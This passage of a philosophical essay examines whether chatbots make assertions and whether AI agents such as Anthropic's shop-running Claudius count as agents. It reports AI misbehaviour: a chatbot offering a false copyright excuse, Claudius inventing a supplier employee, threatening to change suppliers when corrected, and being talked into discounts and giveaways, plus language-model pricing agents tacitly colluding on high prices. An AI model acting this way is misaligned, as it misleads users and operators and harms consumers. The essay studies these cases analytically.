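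The difference is clearer in accountability. The chatbot's withdrawal affected its later replies in that conversation, because the model produced them from text that included the withdrawal. It did not affect what the chatbot told anyone else, so another user could have asked for links a minute later and received the same excuse. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, where a passenger lost money because of a chatbot's false statement, the tribunal held the airline responsible.

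### Why no behaviour would be enough

Fenoglio claims that this would not change no matter how capable the models became. He argues that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlement. In his view, no behaviour can show that a system occupies such a position.

Fenoglio applies this to experiments in which Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and examined how they influenced its reports about its own state. Lindsey found that the model had a limited and very unreliable ability to report what was there. Fenoglio replies that even perfectly reliable reports would not be commitments. One might add that a thermometer reliably reports its own temperature, but nobody can ask it to justify the reading.

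Plenty of roles work the way Fenoglio describes, though he may seem to have simply protected his thesis from evidence. However well a woman keeps a club's accounts, she isn't its treasurer until the club appoints her, and nobody could find out that she is the treasurer by checking her sums.

Still, people's abilities are a reason to give them a position or refuse it. A club prefers a treasurer who can add, and parents begin to hold a child to her promises when she can remember them and resist the temptation to break them. In the same way, it matters whether a chatbot can stand by a true statement under pressure, or remember next week that it withdrew a false one. These abilities would not give it a position among those who keep score, but there would be little point in offering it one without them.

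Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could place artificial systems in such a position, and rules out only that a machine could reach it on its own. This concedes more than he seems to notice, because children don't reach it on their own either. He describes the asymmetry as structural rather than as a temporary limitation of the technology. He may be right about the technology, but the asymmetry could still be temporary if people can change the practice.

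A change might involve a public register that gave a chatbot a permanent identity and recorded what it told pharmacists about medicines. If a pharmacist challenged an entry and an expert panel upheld the challenge, the chatbot would have to correct its answer for everyone. After several upheld challenges, it would lose permission to answer questions about that kind of drug.

The register would give us something like commitments, challenges and sanctions. But if the company that ran the chatbot paid a fine each time and then registered a new chatbot under another name, the pharmacists would really be dealing with the company. The register would make the chatbot answerable only if the record stayed with it and changed what it did.

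### Can a chatbot assert anything?

Philosophers usually discuss this problem as a question about assertion, which is roughly what someone does when she presents a claim as true. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four families. They lead to different conclusions about the sentence on copyright:

| What makes a saying an assertion | Did the chatbot assert that links might violate copyright? |
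|---|---|
| Norms that govern it, such as "say only what you know" | Only if a program can be subject to a norm |
| Its effects, such as a hearer's coming to believe it | Perhaps, since many users would have believed it |
| Its causes, such as the speaker's belief | Only if the model has something like beliefs |
| The commitments that come with it | Not while nobody can hold the chatbot to them |

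*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025) sets two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing something, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement, since it will continue a conspiracy theorist's pamphlet if given the start of one. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still fails the second requirement.

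A user who marks a chatbot's answer as bad doesn't impose a sanction on the chatbot. Companies can use these ratings to train the model, and Fenoglio agrees that such training turns people's assessments into signals that shape later outputs. But the company decides whether a rating has any effect, and the effect may come months later in a different version of the model. The librarian, by contrast, can notice when the visitor stops trusting her and try to win back his trust. So Butlin and Viebahn seem right about ordinary chatbots, though a system with a lasting record might be different.

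Many critics deny that chatbots assert things for a different reason, which is that chatbots have neither beliefs nor any intention to communicate them. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find the case against chatbot assertion weighty but think we should not dismiss the case for it. Magnus and colleagues quote them as saying that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are at least somewhat like beliefs. Williams and Bayne therefore call chatbots "proto-assertors", which places them between things that assert and things that don't. This seems reasonable, because a chatbot can answer a challenge but can't be held to its answer the next day.

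The computational linguist David Schlangen rejects such a compromise. In a keynote lecture, he argued that assertion requires personhood and that language models are not persons, so they can produce only "loose talk" (Schlangen 2025). He also set out the reverse argument that if assertion requires personhood and language models do assert things, then they are persons. Companies make it doubtful that assertion requires personhood, because a company can deny that it knew of a fault although it is a person only in law.

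If chatbots don't assert anything, we need another explanation of how people learn from them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users engage in make-believe, treating the outputs as meaning what the same words would mean from a person, although they literally mean nothing. Magnus and colleagues illustrate the idea with a friend who points out a star by telling you to look up from Orion's belt. Neither of you thinks there is a hunter in the sky, but you find the star. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's output as a claim about copyright and then check whether it is true.

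Magnus and colleagues argue that the same approach fails for apologies, because a user who pretends that the chatbot is sorry learns nothing outside the pretence. They allow that this could change if chatbots apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and did not apologise when they had made none, because an apology would then indicate whether the chatbot had made a mistake and how grave it was.

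The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features against which an apology can be measured, including accepting responsibility, feeling sorrow or guilt, and committing not to do it again. A recording that apologises for keeping callers waiting has almost none of them. The DuckDuckGo chatbot's last apology appeared to have more, since it named the claims it should not have made.

The chatbot's apology lacked more than remorse. It required nobody to give anything up, and nobody could cite it against the chatbot in another conversation. The United States may also have felt nothing when it apologised in 1988 for interning Japanese Americans, but it paid the survivors and made a public commitment that people could cite against it later.

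### A speaker made of people and a machine

A chatbot's sentences may be somebody else's contributions to the conversation. Butlin and Viebahn also consider AI systems that produce assertions on behalf of people, and such systems are clearly possible. If a manager asks a language model to draft a letter and then signs it, the letter's claims are hers, and she can't excuse a false one by saying that she didn't write it.

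Some philosophers extend this to chatbots in general and treat their owners as responsible. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* doubts that this closes the responsibility gap, because the commitments and entitlements of speech hold between particular speakers. The user wanted whoever had made the excuse to defend it. An employee of DuckDuckGo could have apologised for the chatbot, corrected it or even offered compensation, but he had never seen the sentence, so he could hardly have explained what he had meant by it.

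Ferreira (2020), in *Technology-Mediated Communication As Co-Production Between Humans and Machines*, proposes a different speaker, a group that includes people and machines. He relies on Stephanie Collins's account of when a group can have duties. The group needs a procedure for deciding on its goals and on the roles that serve them. Its members must fill these roles, have some influence on the decisions, commit to abiding by them, and know enough to do so. A team that writes a company's announcements can meet these criteria. Ferreira argues that if the team starts to use a language model for its first drafts, the model's work becomes part of the procedure, and we can judge the finished text as the group's own.

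Ferreira's example is a mock news story by GPT-2, an early language model, about a herd of four-horned unicorns in the Andes. A human editor could change the four horns to one, give the corrected text back to the program and let it continue. Together they can avoid a mistake that the program made alone, so Ferreira assesses what the pair can do and sets aside how much the program understands.

He uses Kirsten Martin's scheme to trace responsibility within the group. If users can see and correct an algorithm's errors, they take on responsibility for the result. If the algorithm is a black box to them, the developers are responsible. If users can see the errors but not correct them, the algorithm is not worth using.

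The model probably cannot be a member of Collins's kind of group, since members must commit themselves to the group's procedure. Ferreira offers an alternative. A group can contain resources as well as people, so the model may count as part of its equipment. The proposal then works well for the announcement team, and it also suits the airline in *Moffatt*, which put a chatbot on its website to answer customers. But it no longer makes the chatbot a speaker, since the team's announcement would be the team's own, just as it was when they drafted it on a typewriter.

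The proposal fits the conversation about links less well. The user and the chatbot did not form a group, since they had not agreed to produce anything together. Meta had trained the model and DuckDuckGo had put it on a website, but there is no sign that they shared a procedure for deciding what to say about copyright. The user could see that the excuse was bad but could not fix the program that had produced it. DuckDuckGo might still have been liable if someone had relied on the excuse and lost money, but liability would not mean that the company had decided to give the excuse.

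### A contribution that nobody vouches for

The sentence about copyright was the chatbot's contribution in the sense that matters to Luhmann and Esposito. The user attributed it to the chatbot and objected to it, which changed the course of the conversation. But nobody had vouched for it, so the user could not hold anyone to it afterwards.

This matters in practice when people repeat what they have heard. If the library visitor tells a friend that the article is under copyright and she doubts it, he can send her to the librarian, who will have to defend the claim or retract it. A user who repeats a chatbot's claim can also send his friend to the chatbot, but it will produce a new answer. That answer may contradict the old one, and the chatbot will not owe her an explanation if it does. Unless a company has adopted the claim as its own, the user who repeats it is the first person who has to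 answer for it.

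## A language model that ran a shop: whether the argument from corporations extends to AI agents

An AI agent has tools, so it can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's false answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it. In the spring of 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost.

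### A month behind the counter

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad at which customers paid. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted a month according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The shopkeeper was the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius for the project. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes part of the model's instructions, according to which it owned a vending machine, had the task of making a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

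Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers, who wrote to it on the messaging service Slack. It could search the web, change the prices at the checkout, and email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesalers. Because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, Claudius also had a tool for keeping notes, for instance on its balance and expected cash flow.

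It did some of this competently. When somebody asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When an employee suggested taking orders in advance, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It also refused to explain how to make harmful substances.

But the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It went on charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it offered the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of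 these cubes, which it was going to sell for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts and free goods. One asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

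### A manager and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company ran Claudius on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It gave Claudius a web browser, software for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added two more agents: Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. The business opened branches in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

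After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message it reported takings of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights it exchanged messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the checking procedures were among the most useful changes, and that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

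Anthropic changed so much at once that nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement. Some of it may also have come from easier customers, because Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. When the company let reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* try, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

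### Records of the stock, and a goal that gave way

List and Pettit's definition requires an intentional agent to have states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and an ability to act on both.

Claudius's records represented the stock, and it used them to order more of a product when supplies ran low. Some of the records were false, but beliefs can be false too. Its response to correction is more worrying. On 31 March 2025 it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee it had made up. When a real employee said that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

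Claudius returned to normal after it wrote in its notes about a meeting where Anthropic's security staff supposedly explained everything as an April Fool's joke. This meeting had not happened either. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. For about a day, outside evidence did little to correct what Claudius wrote about itself and its supplier, although it generally tracked its stock of drinks adequately.

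Claudius's instructions gave it the goal of making a profit. List's definition allows somebody else to choose the goal, but the goal has to guide what Claudius did, including when a customer wanted something else. The metal cubes are weak evidence that it didn't, because a shopkeeper who wants a profit can still make a loss if she doesn't know what her goods cost. The discounts are stronger evidence, because Claudius accepted the argument against them and announced a plan to stop, then started offering them again.

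Claudius may therefore have had a different goal. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. On Dennett's test, we should ask which goal would have let us predict the most of its behavior. "Please whoever is asking" predicts the discounts and free cubes much better than "make a profit" does. Neither goal predicts the reply about Irn-Bru, since selling the cans would have pleased the customer and earned about $85. The goal of pleasing people also doesn't predict that Claudius kept refusing to help with harmful substances, even though employees tried hard to get around its refusals. Claudius seems to have had several goals, and the one it acted on often depended on who had written to it last.

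Claudius's ability to act is the easiest condition to check. It could change a price by itself, but it needed people to carry the goods and approve its purchases. A company also needs people to carry its goods, so this doesn't disqualify Claudius.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a more exact test of whether a mental state controls an action. If a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes, then she would not have raised it without that intention, and she would have raised it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. Anthropic found that better instructions reduced the unwise discounts, which suggests that the goals Claudius was given did affect its actions. But in the first phase, with the same goal, it kept a price on one occasion and gave the item away on another. By this test, the profit goal had some control over the shop in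 2025, and more in the second phase than in the first.

### From the corporation to the program

Some philosophers would say that none of this matters, because a program that feels nothing can't have goals at all. Corporations seem to offer a reply to them:

1. Some corporations are intentional agents.
2. Corporations are not conscious.
3. So something can be an intentional agent without being conscious.
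4. Some AI systems meet the conditions that make those corporations intentional agents.
5. So those AI systems are intentional agents, whether or not they are conscious.

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applies to corporations the definition of an agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. The textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation gathers information, keeps it in databases and its employees' heads, draws conclusions through its business procedures, and acts by spending money and signing contracts. Kuipers concludes that people who worry about sharing the world with artificial intelligent creatures are already doing so. As evidence that a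 large company is distinct from even its most powerful member, he points out that Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He thinks corporations are unlikely to be conscious in any meaningful sense.

List makes a similar claim in more philosophical terms. He proposes that group agents are literally a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other institutions that work rather like computations. He also compares Dennett's test with Alan Turing's, in which an observer tries to tell a machine's written replies from a person's. List expects that anything we can successfully interpret as an agent will usually do well in some such imitation game, and vice versa.

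List's classification can make the conclusion that Claudius is an agent seem better supported than it is. If a corporation is an AI system, then some AI systems are agents, but sharing that category with corporations doesn't make Claudius one. We still have to check Claudius's representations and goals, and the evidence on those is mixed.

The claim that corporations are intentional agents is disputed. A follower of Weber will say that only the directors and employees act, but this objection does not apply to Claudius. Moen explains a company's judgements by what its members believe and want, whereas nobody at Anthropic wanted to give away a tungsten cube at the company's expense, at least not as shopkeeper. According to List, the difference is that people make up a group but only cause an AI system to exist. An AI system's attitudes depend on its designers only in the way an adult's character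 depends on her parents. In this one respect, a program's agency is easier to defend than a company's, because a program has no members to whom we could credit its decisions.

Corporations are probably not conscious, though the debate about whether the United States is conscious indicates that this is uncertain. The argument requires only the weaker claim that a company's agency doesn't depend on its feeling anything, and the usual explanation of how companies form and act on consistent judgements doesn't involve feeling.

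### What conscious members contribute

Even if a corporation is not itself conscious, it includes conscious people who understand its business, care how it goes, and can suffer if it goes wrong. So corporations show at most that an agent doesn't have to be conscious as a whole, not that an agent can have no consciousness anywhere in it, as Claudius would if language models feel nothing.

Some of what Kuipers says supports this objection. He says that most of a corporation's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members, including their knowledge of how things are done there. He also thinks that a corporation can't feel shame or guilt, and so can't have a conscience. He suggests that it should rely on its members' sense of right and wrong instead of subordinating that sense to profit. List discusses a similar worry from a reviewer of his paper, that companies may respond to reasons only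 because their members do, and an AI system has no members from whom it could get this ability.

One reply is that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. The workers who had to choose between a pay rise and protection from electric shocks could end up with a decision that all of them rejected. The company's judgement therefore need not match any member's conscious judgement, but it still depends on conscious people. Each worker understood the questions before voting on them, and somebody had to understand the minutes to buy the equipment.

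List has a better reply, that it does not matter how a system comes to respond to reasons, as long as it does. A corporation does so through its members, but there might be other ways. Whether a system without members can understand, care and be open to punishment is partly an empirical question, and Project Vend offers some evidence.

The first issue is understanding. An engineer at Anthropic proposed that Claudius agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius raised no objection, and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans this kind of contract. A conscious person caught the problem, but she did so by supplying a fact about American law that a program could have looked up. Seymour Cash had missed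 it because, as Anthropic observes, it ran on the same model as Claudius and tended to miss the same things. Ordinary companies benefit from having members who know different things, which doesn't obviously depend on what those members feel.

Caring is harder to replace. A woman who had put her savings into a shop would hesitate to give away a tungsten cube, even if someone asked nicely. Claudius's instructions mentioned bankruptcy, but it would not have lost a home or a night's sleep if the shop had failed. Feelings may help keep people's goals steady when others push against them.

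However, a company can be careless even when its members care. List retells Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been sloppy at every level, although its employees almost certainly cared whether passengers drowned. Better procedures might have saved the ship. Procedures also helped Claudius, which quoted more realistic prices once it had to check them, without anyone having to make it care about anything. This suggests that rules can partly substitute for caring, but only up to a point, as the reporters who emptied the shop showed.

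Another part of the objection concerns punishment. If a court fines a company, the owners and employees will feel the loss, whereas a fine would only lower a number in Claudius's notes. List suggests that society should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if they qualify as responsible agents or if a legal representative takes full responsibility for them. In the second case, people outside the system would feel the loss, as people inside a company do. But the ability to suffer a punishment matters to whether something can be held responsible, not to whether it has goals. A wolf has goals, even though fining it would be useless. This part of the objection therefore doesn't weaken the argument for intentional agency, but it does give us a reason not to extend that argument to responsibility.

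Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no humans in it, not even shareholders. Suppose an ordinary firm reached that state by replacing its employees with programs one at a time, and that it continued to keep accurate records, honour its contracts and revise its plans. It would be odd if the firm stopped being an agent on the day the last clerk left, when it behaved just as it had the day before. Searle would have disagreed, because he thought that only something capable of consciousness can have real beliefs. His followers have to accept that two firms could behave identically, both internally and externally, while only one of them wanted to make a profit.

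No such firm exists yet, but Andon Labs has gone further than the office fridge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent named Luna manages two human employees. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It chose the stock, logo and staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. People helped with the lease and permits, and Andon Labs is the legal employer.

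### Whether an agent must have something at stake

Enactivists reject List's conditions altogether. They trace agency to the way in which living things keep themselves alive. As Fourie summarises their argument, Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that current language models are not agents because agency requires three other things:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that its boundary doesn't depend on how an observer draws it.
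- Normativity: the conditions of the system's own existence determine what counts as going well or badly for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, and is not just at their mercy.

A bacterium meets all of these. It builds the membrane that separates it from the water, dies if it runs out of nutrients, and can swim towards sugar. Claudius does much worse. Anthropic decided which model, notes and tools made up Claudius, and it replaced the model but kept the name. A balance below $0 counted as failure only because the instructions defined it that way, and the program could have kept running at minus $500 if the engineers had allowed it. Claudius did regulate its exchanges to some extent, for instance by reordering drinks before they ran out, but mostly it answered people who wrote to it.

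It is less clear what an enactivist should say about companies. Kuipers thinks that corporations have something like a drive to survive, because those that fail to protect their wealth disappear, whereas a robot may or may not have one. A company also recruits its own members and ends if it can't pay its debts. If that is enough for agency, companies are agents and Claudius is not, because they don't meet the same conditions. If an agent must also be a living organism, companies are not agents either, and the argument fails at its first step. Either way, enactivists can consistently resist the argument.

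Their conditions seem too strict for some purposes. Imagine a charity whose founders instruct it to close as soon as a certain disease has disappeared. It raises money, buys vaccines and sends them where the disease is spreading, and every success brings its closure nearer. Its goal explains almost everything it does, and its survival plays no part in the explanation. An enactivist could answer that the goal came from living people, who do have something at stake. That is true, but the goal's origin doesn't settle whether the charity has it.

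We can predict whether Claudius will lower the price of a drink without knowing whether the shop's survival matters to Claudius. We do need to know that to judge whether bankruptcy would be bad for Claudius itself, and nothing in Project Vend suggests that it would be.

### Playing the shopkeeper

A language model can write like a shopkeeper, a customer or a thief, depending on its instructions. So one might think Claude only played someone who wanted to make a profit, as an actress may play a baker without wanting to sell bread. The blue blazer episode seems to support this. Anthropic describes it as the model slipping into the role of a real human, and the AI shopkeeper may have been another role.

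In his paper on free will, List considers the related objection that a model giving inconsistent answers to different users may have no stable states behind its words. It may be a "stochastic parrot", Emily Bender and colleagues' term for a program that produces whatever text fits the statistical patterns in its data. List replies with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that a model trained to predict text may acquire something like beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps it predict. He also cites experiments by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. These representations changed little when the researchers reworded their prompts.

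Such findings help with beliefs but not much with goals. A map of New York doesn't make anybody want to go there.

For goals, it is more useful to ask which thing is supposed to have them. List argues that properties such as free will belong to a whole system that makes choices, not to the computer it runs on. By the same reasoning, the goal of making a profit would belong to Claudius, the combination of a model with certain instructions, notes and tools, whose only role was to run the shop. It would not belong to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could take on many roles and was answering other people's questions on other subjects at the same time.

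The comparison with the actress is also imperfect. Her bread is a prop and she goes home after the performance, whereas Claudius took real money for real drinks and had no other life to return to. A company's purpose may come from a document too, and a manager acts in a role that somebody else defined. Most people play such a role at work and still have goals there, so playing a role does not rule out having a goal.

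The worry is more serious when the role doesn't last. During the second phase, Anthropic's employees voted on a name for the chief executive agent. One of them, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg". Another claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had voted for it, then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted this and announced that Mihir was now the elected chief executive. Anthropic had to intervene to restore Seymour Cash to the post.

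Somebody was trying to confuse Claudius in that case, but nobody was when the two agents wrote to each other through the night about transcendence. For hours, they stopped pursuing the aim of selling drinks. A tired employee may also lose track of her job, but she or a colleague usually notices. Claudius's only colleague at the time had lost track too, and Anthropic ended the habit by giving firmer instructions. So the goal was stable partly because engineers kept restoring it. If an agent kept its aims through months of pressure without such intervention, there would be much less reason to suspect that it was only playing a part.

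### Agency by degrees

The evidence about Claudius doesn't clearly settle whether it is an agent, and several philosophers think that agency comes in degrees. Fourie describes three accounts of this kind. Floridi and Sanders's criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability can serve as increasingly demanding levels of agency. Dung lists goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI systems by their autonomy, their efficacy, the complexity of their goals and their generality (roughly, the range of tasks they can handle).

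Floridi and Sanders's levels would not help much in assessing the model that ran the shop, since even a spam filter can reach the highest of them. Dung's list is more useful because it includes goals and planning. The following scores are rough, and another reader of Anthropic's two reports might raise or lower some of them. "Intentionality" here means having states that are about something, such as the stock.

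| Dimension | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Low: often gave up profit when a customer asked | Medium: few weeks with a loss, but still easy to trick |
| Autonomy | Medium: set its own prices, while people approved purchases | Medium: much the same, and staff had to undo several decisions |
| Efficacy | Low: made real sales but lost money | Medium: sold goods in three cities, which people delivered |
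| Planning | Low: dropped its plan to end discounts within days | Medium: set itself reminders and checked before quoting prices |
| Intentionality | Medium: tracked the stock but invented an employee of its supplier | Medium: tracked costs as well but believed a false election result |

A well-run grocery firm would score higher on most of these, especially planning. If agency is a matter of degree, the claim should be that AI systems meet the same conditions as corporations to some extent, and the conclusion weakens in the same way. Claudius was less of an agent than the firm, and more of one at the end of 2025 than at the beginning.

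A scale of agency doesn't settle the dispute with the enactivists, who would object to the choice of dimensions. It also can't determine how much agency is enough for a given purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest looking at the combination of dimensions instead of the total, because different profiles call for different kinds of oversight.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy that covered the case but had forgotten it, so somebody had to remind it first. By then Luna could end a person's job at the shop, which is much more power than Claudius had over a fridge, but it still did not keep track of its own plans reliably. Averaging the two scores would hide this combination, which its supervisors most need to watch.

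## Software dealing with software: pricing programs, naming games and groups of AI agents

The agents in Anthropic's shop kept to their task partly because engineers stepped in. Other programs deal mainly with one another, and some arrive at steady prices, a shared name or a division of labour that nobody prescribed. If none of these programs is conscious, they may have produced a social order that none of them experiences. Whether "social" is the right word depends on how each program takes the others into account.

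### High prices without an agreement

Two firms that sell similar products earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Competition authorities usually act only against firms that explicitly agree not to undercut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs could keep prices high without such an agreement. The programs competed in a simulated market. They began with no knowledge of the market, were not told to cooperate, and could not exchange messages.

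Each program could charge one of 15 prices. It kept a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the two firms might have charged in the last period, and a column for each price it might charge next. The number in a cell, called Q, estimated the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updated the cell it had just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation)

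In the main experiment α was 0.15, so each update gave new experience a weight of 15% and the old estimate 85%. The other constant, δ, was 0.95, so profit one period later counted for 95% as much as profit now. Suppose a cell contains 6, the program earns 0.3, and the highest number in the row for the new pair of prices is 6.2. The cell then becomes 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03. At first the programs chose prices at random to try them all. Over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest Q.

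Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what each firm earns if both choose their best price for a single period. The monopoly profit is what each earns if one owner sets both prices. If these were €100 and €200, a profit gain of 85% would mean each firm earned €185. In the main experiment, the average profit gain over 1,000 sessions was 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

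High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%. Both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. Undercutting reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, the program that made it lowered its price further in the next period, before its rival had responded. By then, both programs' tables contained low prices for that situation.

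Such punishment can work only if future profits matter enough, and it becomes harder with more competitors. The results fit this:

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Customers see the products as identical | Over 77% |
| Future profits count for much less (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

Most of the last figure may be due to rounding, since the programs could not choose the exact competitive price. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned little more than the competitive profit.

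### Adaptation or social action

The learning rule treats a rival's price like any other feature of the situation. If the programs had been selling umbrellas, their tables could have used weather records in the same way. Yet an observer who saw only the prices might think that one program had threatened the other and then carried out the threat.

Unlike the weather, a rival adapts in return. Each program updates its table in response to what the other does, and each ends up with prices that make sense only against a rival that punishes undercutting. This is part of what Luhmann called double contingency, in which each side chooses in view of the other's choice, but nothing in the table represents the rival as something that could have chosen otherwise. There is also no utterance, because the programs have only the price. A shopkeeper who raises her price may be hinting to the shop across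 the road that both could charge more, and its owner can tell the hint from the price.

Another of Calvano and colleagues' experiments supports calling this mutual adaptation rather than social action. They took programs that had learned to keep prices high and paired them with programs that had learned the same with other partners. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered fairly quickly as the new pairs adapted. The initial drop shows that the programs had not learned a rule of cooperation they could apply to any competitor.

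Not all learning programs behave this way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other kinds of program in a market where the products were identical and the cheapest seller got every customer. After ten million periods, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were close to the competitive level.

Language models seem to take their rivals into account in a richer way. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but not that its competitor was a program. In every period, the agent wrote down its plans and insights, which it received again in the next. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. In half of the runs, the researchers warned the agents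 against undermining profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. In the other half, they told the agents that a lower price usually sells more, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, while sentences about undercutting led to lower prices, so the effect depended on what the researchers inserted and not just on the interruption.

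An agent that keeps its price up to avoid provoking its competitor is treating the competitor as something that will respond to its choice. This is closer to double contingency than a table of past prices is, and it doesn't depend on the agent feeling afraid. It still falls short of an agreement, because each agent addresses its plans only to itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a typical run in which two language models tried different prices for 75 rounds, one starting as high as $5, and then both settled at about $1.79, although neither had proposed that price to the other.

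How the models treat a rival also depends on how engineers set them up. Bichler and colleagues found that prices stayed high when both agents saw the full record of past prices and chose a new price every period. When they instead received summaries and set a range of probable prices for the next 25 periods, prices fell towards the competitive level. A company's choices in deploying an agent can therefore affect what its customers pay, even if nobody there intends high prices. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, told lawyers in 2026, in a remark quoted by Fish and colleagues.

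### How a population of models settled on a name

The pricing programs' habits suited one partner, but a convention such as shaking hands has to work with strangers too. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether populations of language models can form such a convention by playing a naming game, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

Most populations had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and the largest had 200. At each step the experimenters' software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent received a record of its last five encounters, including both players' choices and the points it had won or lost. It had no information that it belonged to a population or that its partners changed, and it got no reward for agreement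 across the population.

At first several letters were about equally common. Then one spread until every agent used it. Three of the four models reached this point at about the same speed, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer.

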